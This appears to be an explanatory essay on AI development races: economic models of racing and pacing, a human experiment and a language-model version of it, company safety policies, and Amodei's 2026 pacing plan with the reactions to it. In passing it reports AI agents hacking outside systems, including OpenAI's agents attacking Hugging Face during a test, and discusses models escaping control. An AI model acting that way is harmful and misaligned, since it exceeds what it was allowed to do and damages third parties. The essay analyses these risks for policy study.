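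For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. If neither knows any capabilities, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risk to compensate. If both know both capabilities, the chance rises to 42 per cent. The weaker team would give up all its precautions if that let it win, since it considers losing no better than a disaster. The stronger team knows this, so it keeps its safety level no higher than its lead. If its lead is 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

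In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But sharing this information can be safer than keeping it secret. With e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by merging, building trust or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards methods for which skill matters more than risk-taking, which corresponds to a larger µ. But the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, while a real developer can watch its rivals and change its level in response.

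### Racing or pacing over time

Amodei's proposal that companies slow down together prompted Fudenberg and Koh to write *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They modeled two rival firms that care only about profit and can respond to each other, to find out when the firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to.

At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is flat-out racing. A safety threshold, meaning the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold, nobody is in danger. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) may grow with the distance. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm caused it.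 Until then a firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB),

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's. Each firm discounts future profit at a rate r.

The main theorem applies to equilibria in which the firms' plans depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. The theorem compares the hazard with two cutoffs.

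| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard grows with distance, the relevant figure is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. In the bottom row, the theorem rules out the plan of always racing, but not every other plan that involves some risk.

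Both cutoffs come from weighing faster growth against the hazard of racing. If two firms race instead of moving along the threshold together, each firm's capability grows faster by 1 − g, but its profit grows faster by only (1 − g)(α − β) because its rival is also speeding up. Below the first cutoff, the extra growth outweighs the hazard. Either firm can also secure at least the racing payoff by racing alone, so a promise to pace would not hold.

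The second cutoff comes from the case where a firm slightly ahead has reached the threshold while its rival races to catch up. If the leader slows to the speed of safety for a while, it avoids the hazard and gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β does not affect the cutoff. Above this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Only a leader can avoid the hazard this way, because if the firms are level and one slows down, the other crosses the threshold anyway and exposes both to the danger.

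Suppose that g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.6 and r = 0.5, that time is in years, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and pace for ever, each gets

1 / [r − g(α − β)] = 1 / 0.3 = 3.33.

If both race for ever and the hazard is λ, each gets

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ] = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

Racing is therefore worth 5 at a hazard of 0.1 and 2 at a hazard of 0.4, and it equals pacing at 0.2. Comparing payoffs alone does not establish an equilibrium. For that we need the cutoffs, which are 0.2 and 0.5 here. At a hazard of 0.1, the firms race. At 0.4 they can sustain pacing, but, much as in the stag hunt, if each expects the other to race, both race and get 2 instead of 3.33.

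A hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year. Firms that race for ever under that hazard are certain to meet disaster eventually, after ten years on average. They accept this because they discount the future and would lose only their profits in a disaster. The best outcome for both firms could therefore be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they took society's losses into account.

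Cooperation between firms does not guarantee safety either. At a hazard of 0.4, the two firms in this example could earn even more by taking turns at risky development than they do by pacing.

Whether firms should pause also depends on how far they have already gone. Waiting for safety research is risky because models already in use above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause. In the example with a hazard of 0.4, two evenly matched firms do better to wait only if safety research needs no more than about a year to catch up; otherwise, they do better to keep racing. Firms that delay an agreement to pace themselves can therefore get so far ahead of safety research that they no longer have a reason to agree.

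Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.08 and 0.2, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.1, though racing remains possible too. More surprisingly, the range in which racing is the only equilibrium also shrinks when firms hurt each other more. If β rises to 0.9, the first cutoff falls to 0.05, because two firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little by speeding up together.

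### Hidden progress

AI companies usually have stronger models than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, until the firm deploys its model. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race in secret for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival will then start racing too, but it cannot close the lead.

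A longer lag increases both this lead and the temptation to race. In the example above, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.4 if the lag is shorter than about three years. At a hazard of 0.25, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about seven months. Above the second cutoff, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag. Joint racing is an equilibrium however short the lag, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, track their unreleased models.

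Here information about rivals makes people safer, whereas in the 2013 model it endangered them. In the 2013 model, a team chooses its safety level once, so it can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. A firm that chooses repeatedly can also respond when a rival cheats, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI companies release models every few months and can often respond to each other, which favours openness. If one company's AI could improve decisively within weeks, the 2013 model would be the better guide.

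In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold moves at the same speed whatever the firms do. Firms cannot speed it up by spending more on safety or by using more capable AI for safety research. If more capable AI in fact helps safety research a great deal, racing reduces safety less than the model implies.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

A company might develop AI quickly even without rivals, to profit sooner. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the causes of fast development using a model of three competing laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable.

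When the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each may use for such research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent. Gan chose the rule that best serves the laboratories' joint interests, without counting the harm to others or what customers lose by waiting. The laboratories would therefore all prefer the slower pace if they could bind each other to it.

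Acting separately, they don't choose that pace, because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. To measure how much each reason matters, Gan removed them from the model one at a time. Removing the contest for the prize first eliminates over 90 per cent of the difference in risk. The contest's share depends on the order of removal, and averaged over both orders it is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

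Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from the model, and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would choose that speed. The model shows how strong the rivalry would have to be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that one is under way.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Raising the share of computing power used for safety from the assumed 5 per cent to 25 per cent would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 54 per cent if the laboratories kept racing. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. If a single laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common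 rule.

Gan's most unexpected remedy is for every laboratory to publish its discoveries about capabilities immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would bear the whole danger of its own research, because that research would advance everyone. They would therefore choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and withhold much of what they find, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

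### When a country would pause on its own account

Governments may fear a disaster more than firms do, since they stand to lose more than profit. Roussel and colleagues calculated how harmful a country would have to consider losing control of AI before it preferred to stop developing superintelligence. They again use C for the loss from a disaster, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. In their harshest case, a safe defeat is worth 0.

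Suppose that two countries are level, so that a joint pause gives each an even chance of winning and is again worth 0.5. With the setting they use for well-informed enemies, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, but its AI then has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Racing alone is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the rivalry is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each country should pause even if the other is racing.

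A large lead changes these figures. Suppose one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. By the model's equations, the leader should pause if C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The country behind should join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. If both countries put C at 2.5, the leader pauses and the other races to overtake it. This result is awkward for those who want a large lead so that they can be careful, because their caution gives the rival a chance to overtake them.

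Uncertainty makes a pause easier. If the outcome depends less closely on capability, a country gains less by racing, and the two thresholds for evenly matched countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model's exact thresholds are hard to trust because the same number, 15 per cent, determines both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it brings. If that number were 5 per cent, C would have to be above 2.9 instead of 1.6 for a joint pause between level countries to hold. Nobody knows whether the speed gained by cutting corners is related to the danger in this way.

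Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety as evidence that concern about AI is growing. Some of this evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence and where two of the researchers work. The evidence shows that many people are worried, but not how a government would weigh a disaster against defeat by a rival.

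### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race.

In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the player's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60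 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer with a maximum of 90 per cent than with 60, and they expected players with a greater general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. In the main regressions, which cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in both groups. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent.

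A simple model makes the first failure less surprising. Suppose players can only be always safe or always unsafe, and let p be the maximum risk. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so two safe players expect 59 points each. If one switches to unsafe play, that player wins the race and expects 121.6 × (1 − p), which is more than 59 when p is below 0.515. Two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − p) each. If one switches to safe play, that player loses the race and expects 5.4, which is an improvement only when p is above 0.921. Below 0.515 the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, above 0.921 it is for both to be safe, and in between either outcome is an equilibrium. The registered comparison was between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, both in the middle range.

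Real players have more options, and these make always playing safe a poor strategy. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player can play unsafe once, then copy the opponent's safe moves and win by half a step with little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the opponent, always playing safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At the 90 per cent risk level, the only equilibrium in which both players used the same strategy was for both to start safe and then copy each other.

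After the registered tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to answer unsafe moves with unsafe moves. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one (a coefficient of 0.607). This estimate applies to players who had just played safe themselves and were in an average position in the race. If such a player would otherwise have been unsafe half the time, the probability rises to about 65 per cent. In a second regression, of the kind the researchers had registered, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

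The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, a larger lead was associated with less unsafe play (a coefficient of −0.296 per step), but the result was barely significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns in data they had already collected, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

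Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people act less safely than they would have alone. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas in a race to build superintelligence, the winner's mistakes would hurt a careful loser too.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on this game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rate of unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

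GPT-5.4-nano's 54 per cent was close to the human average, but the model did not play much like people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but one of the weakest predictors of this model's. People also varied much more than most of the models. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

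The models' choices may be weak evidence of any stable attitude to safety. Instructions to play as a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models the researchers tested this way. Among people, appetite for risk made almost no difference, though the comparison is loose because an instruction differs from a person's own disposition.

The researchers also checked whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. The seven other models may well do better, and stronger ones now exist. Still, a model can make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of who is ahead, so researchers cannot simply substitute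 language models for people in studies of racing.

### From stylised races to real ones

In these models, self-interested rivals who judge the danger correctly can still end up in an unsafe race, or they can hold back. Which outcome applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, or to the United States and China, depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much extra profit a lead brings and how fast safety research advances compared with AI itself.

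Results that hold in several different models deserve more trust than any one model's numbers. In the 2013 model, Roussel and colleagues' model and Gan's model, making victory less valuable relative to defeat leads to more caution. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals do not respond. But the effect of knowing a rival's progress differs between models, so basing a policy of secrecy on the 2013 result alone would be unwise.

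Simple models also leave out a developer's own reasons to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant argues that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, because the public and regulators would turn against them. The same expert suggests that developers could jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it. American nuclear operators did something similar within a year of the accident by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

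This kind of caution works best against visible accidents that people can trace to one company. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a pressure against caution that arises as AI does more work than people can realistically check. Companies then gain by using it unchecked and leave much of the risk to others.

The models describe states less well than companies. A government is not a single player with a fixed C, because its officials disagree about the danger and an election can replace them halfway through an agreement. A country that loses the race may also go on to build its own superintelligence, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model the game ends once the first one is built.

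The experiment is closer to real behaviour in that it involved actual people, but they were playing for a few pounds and had no colleagues, investors or laws to answer to. Companies' testing records would be better evidence. If competition makes developers cut back on safety, we would expect them to test a model for less time when a rival has just released a strong one than when no rival has. An outside evaluator with access to several companies' records could check this.

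## How the reasoning has shaped decisions about AI

The heads of the leading AI companies have made parts of the racing argument in founding statements, safety policies and emails. These documents show which premises they cited but are weaker evidence of the leaders' motives, because someone who mainly wants profit or fame can also say that AI is coming anyway.

### Why careful people joined the race

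In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He answered "almost definitely not", and concluded that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His argument combines premise 4, that someone will build it anyway, with a version of premise 5 in which the dangerous rival is an American company. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had not written it for the public, so it is better evidence of his motives than a press release would be.

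Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach. When it did, they wanted a leading research institution to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. Here OpenAI applied premise 3 to influence, reasoning that people who do not build the most advanced systems lose their say over them.

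The Charter also contained a promise not to race. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, so the promise would have little effect unless OpenAI trusted its competitors.

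Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic describes its work as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Amodei gave a fuller account in November 2026. He had come to think that the danger depends on how people build AI, so a careful company could make the total risk lower than it would be without that company. Other companies could adopt its safety methods, and competition for staff would push them to copy its good practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

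Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It requires more than premise 4, because Anthropic also has to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to outweigh the harm of speeding them up. Amodei says a company has the most influence when it leads, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

An early decision by Anthropic shows the trade-off. By its own account, the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint delayed public chatbots by a few months at most, which gives some support to premise 4. Premise 3 might imply that holding back would ruin the company, but Anthropic later became one of the leaders.

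Musk followed a similar path. In March 2023 he both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and incorporated an AI company, xAI. He said in July that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. By then, people who feared AI had started three companies to build it, in each case partly because they did not trust the existing ones.

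### Competitors in the safety policies

The leading companies have also published policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier. A "Critical" model, which could open up a new kind of threat, needs safeguards even during development.

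One clause allows OpenAI to change its own requirements for a kind of capability if another developer produces a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

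The clause relies on the futility claim, a form of premise 4. That claim makes most sense for misuse. If terrorists can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little by making its own model refuse. The claim makes much less sense for misalignment, because a competitor's unsafe model does not make OpenAI's model any safer. If each model independently has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent with both models, instead of 10 per cent with one.

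Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. One worry is that companies with such clauses could keep lowering their standards in response to each other. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's is meant to prevent this, and it would work if companies could all see each other's safeguards. But if two companies each wrongly believed that the other's safeguards were weaker, both could lower their own. The 2025 clause, which plans for a careless rival, also marks a change from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI said it would stop competing if a careful rival got ahead.

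Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment, whatever other companies did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

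Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with conditional ones. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem": if one developer paused and others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning uses premises 3 and 4. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

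Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it roughly defines as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

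That does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against at least one careless competitor. A pause might matter most in such a race, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model, as in Roussel and colleagues', rivals have the strongest reasons to take risks when they are nearly level.

There is a good argument for conditional promises. In a stag hunt, promising to hold back if the other player does gives them a reason to hold back, while promising to hold back regardless may only invite them to take advantage. But Anthropic's condition is hard to meet, because a single secretive competitor, perhaps in China, could prevent Anthropic from having strong evidence about all its competitors.

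Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with competitors. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Some of the strictest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND study had described protecting a model against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

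Anthropic also cited politics as a reason for promising less. It wrote that governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first, while discussion of safety had made little progress in Washington. The US government's belief in the racing argument therefore contributed to the company's decision.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor recounts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far. Anthropic says that the old policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic dropped its promise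 to pause regardless of competitors after less than two and a half years, before the promise was ever tested.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Seven months later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the whole industry to slow down. That week, Anthropic had disclosed another case of an AI model hacking outside systems, and one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, saying that people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026)).

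Amodei had changed his mind because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors, which he thought had made progress drastically faster since about that summer. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

That is a fair point about research, but the letter that Musk signed in 2023 also called on developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and on governments to build institutions that could enforce them. Neither required stronger models. Amodei now counts more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, and a pause in 2023 would have provided some of that time too.

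Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. The first is for each leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, including during training, and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for anyone else.

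In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They would need the government's help because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law. In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

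The order reflects which rivals Amodei trusts. Evaluators would let American companies see whether the others were slowing down, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Amodei wants to negotiate with China but also keep a lead over it. The Indian Express reports that he insisted a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He backed limits on chip sales, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model.

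This condition limits how long pacing can delay AI development. Mint cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download), many of them Chinese, were 4.4 months behind the best American ones. If American companies progressed at half speed while Chinese companies kept their old pace, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month, and China would draw level after 8.8 months. By then the Americans would be 4.4 months behind their original schedule. If they stopped completely, China would draw level after 4.4 months, again with the Americans 4.4 months behind schedule. However they spread the slowdown, they lose the lead once their total delay equals it.

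Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". On these figures, he could get that only if China slowed down too, or if chip controls and better security widened the gap first. If the leading developers slowed down, China would probably slow somewhat even without an agreement, because developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published work and by distilling their models. Some people think the lead is larger than Mozilla's estimate. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought China was too far behind for pacing to endanger Western dominance.

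Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. Without answers, nobody can say how much safety is worth giving up to prevent that lead.

### Support and suspicion

Amodei's main competitors quickly agreed with him. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought the essay pointed in the right direction but needed work on the details, and mentioned his company's proposal for a standards body. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported evaluators and wanted mechanisms that would make the plan "more than just talk". He also wanted to spread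 AI's benefits faster and keep a few companies from controlling the technology (The Indian Express).

They did not all agree to the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not address the two dangers that worried Amodei most, because both can arise before release. AI helps to build its successors inside the laboratory, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a test. Rivals and the public would also know less about what capabilities each company had.

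Other people in the industry suspected that the leaders were protecting their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that a handful of laboratories would not solve AI safety behind closed doors, and asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. Analysts at PitchBook, quoted in Mint, argued that audits and complicated rules would burden start-ups that give their models away and cannot afford to comply. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already suggested that AI companies were talking up security dangers because they planned to sell security products. Huang has a commercial interest in playing down those dangers, because Nvidia sells the chips that everyone in the race needs.

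David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He accused them of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack (The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, and OpenAI had already paused some training on its own. But he overlooks the reason for coordination, which is that a company that slows down alone can still face danger from its rivals. His point about lawsuits also weakens the argument that rivalry forces companies to race, because a company that fears liability enough to slow down is not driven by rivalry alone.

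In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made the most careful criticism. Karpf believed Amodei was sincere, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and proposing rules that all suited it. Karpf thought Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would wait until 2027 to sell shares while it concentrated on safety, according to Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*.

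Karpf also doubted that evaluators could stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the banks, whereas a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators. Evaluators with the same skills as Anthropic's staff but a fraction of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned the same, the money would have to come from people who had invested in the company's success. Karpf compared such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other companies, which would answer part of this objection if governments also chose the evaluators and decided who paid them.

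The public record shows that Anthropic was about to sell shares and that its plan would not weaken its commercial position much. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The claim that he proposed the plan to protect that advantage is an inference. His motive can't be determined from the timing, because a sincere leader and a cynical one would both find it easiest to propose a slowdown while ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is slightly ahead can gain by slowing down purely because it wants to avoid a disaster. A company's support for pacing while it was falling behind would be better evidence of its motives.

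### Washington and Beijing

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said that very negative forces were bringing up dangers that would not happen.

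His reply combines premise 2 with a denial of the danger. If racing adds no risk, any advantage over China is worth having, so premise 5 needs almost no support. Amodei also believes an authoritarian lead would be terrible. The two men disagree mainly about how likely a disaster is, and a better estimate of China's strength would do little to resolve that.

Trump repeated the slogan in capital letters on Truth Social the next day. He called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*). In a phone call to a conference where Huang was speaking, he called the fears a hoax and said robots would not take over the world. He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".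 Sacks was accusing the same companies of wanting regulation because they would profit from it, which contradicts Trump's accusation if both men meant the same rules.

China's foreign ministry warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could undermine efforts to govern AI. Mint presented the warning as a reply to Trump. Republic World described it as a response to the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security, a view Amodei and Trump share. The state-run *Global Times*, as quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

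China's objection raises a real difficulty for the plan, because Amodei asks Beijing to join a safety agreement while asking Washington to deny China chips. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the agreement was meant to preserve an American lead, since Amodei says openly that he wants to preserve one. Amodei could reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each denied the other technology. But their arsenals were roughly equal at the time, and neither side had to accept being permanently behind.

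Governments did take some smaller steps. When Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump's administration had called the danger a hoax only weeks earlier. A hotline is easy for both countries to accept because it doesn't slow either country's AI development, and each would want to know about an accident in the other. The White House's accord with AI companies that month also encouraged them to admit evaluators, much as Amodei had proposed.

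Trump's public position stayed mixed. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Like Amodei, he now accepted some precautions provided the United States kept up with China, but he wanted far fewer.

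### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had started to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

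OpenAI said it stopped because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Once it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have such capabilities, its policy required safeguards during development as well as before release. This requirement gave OpenAI a reason to stop, although the same policy allowed it to relax its requirements because of a competitor.

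Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that moving research to more secure systems caused significant costs and delays, and that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activities it covered. Staff had to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

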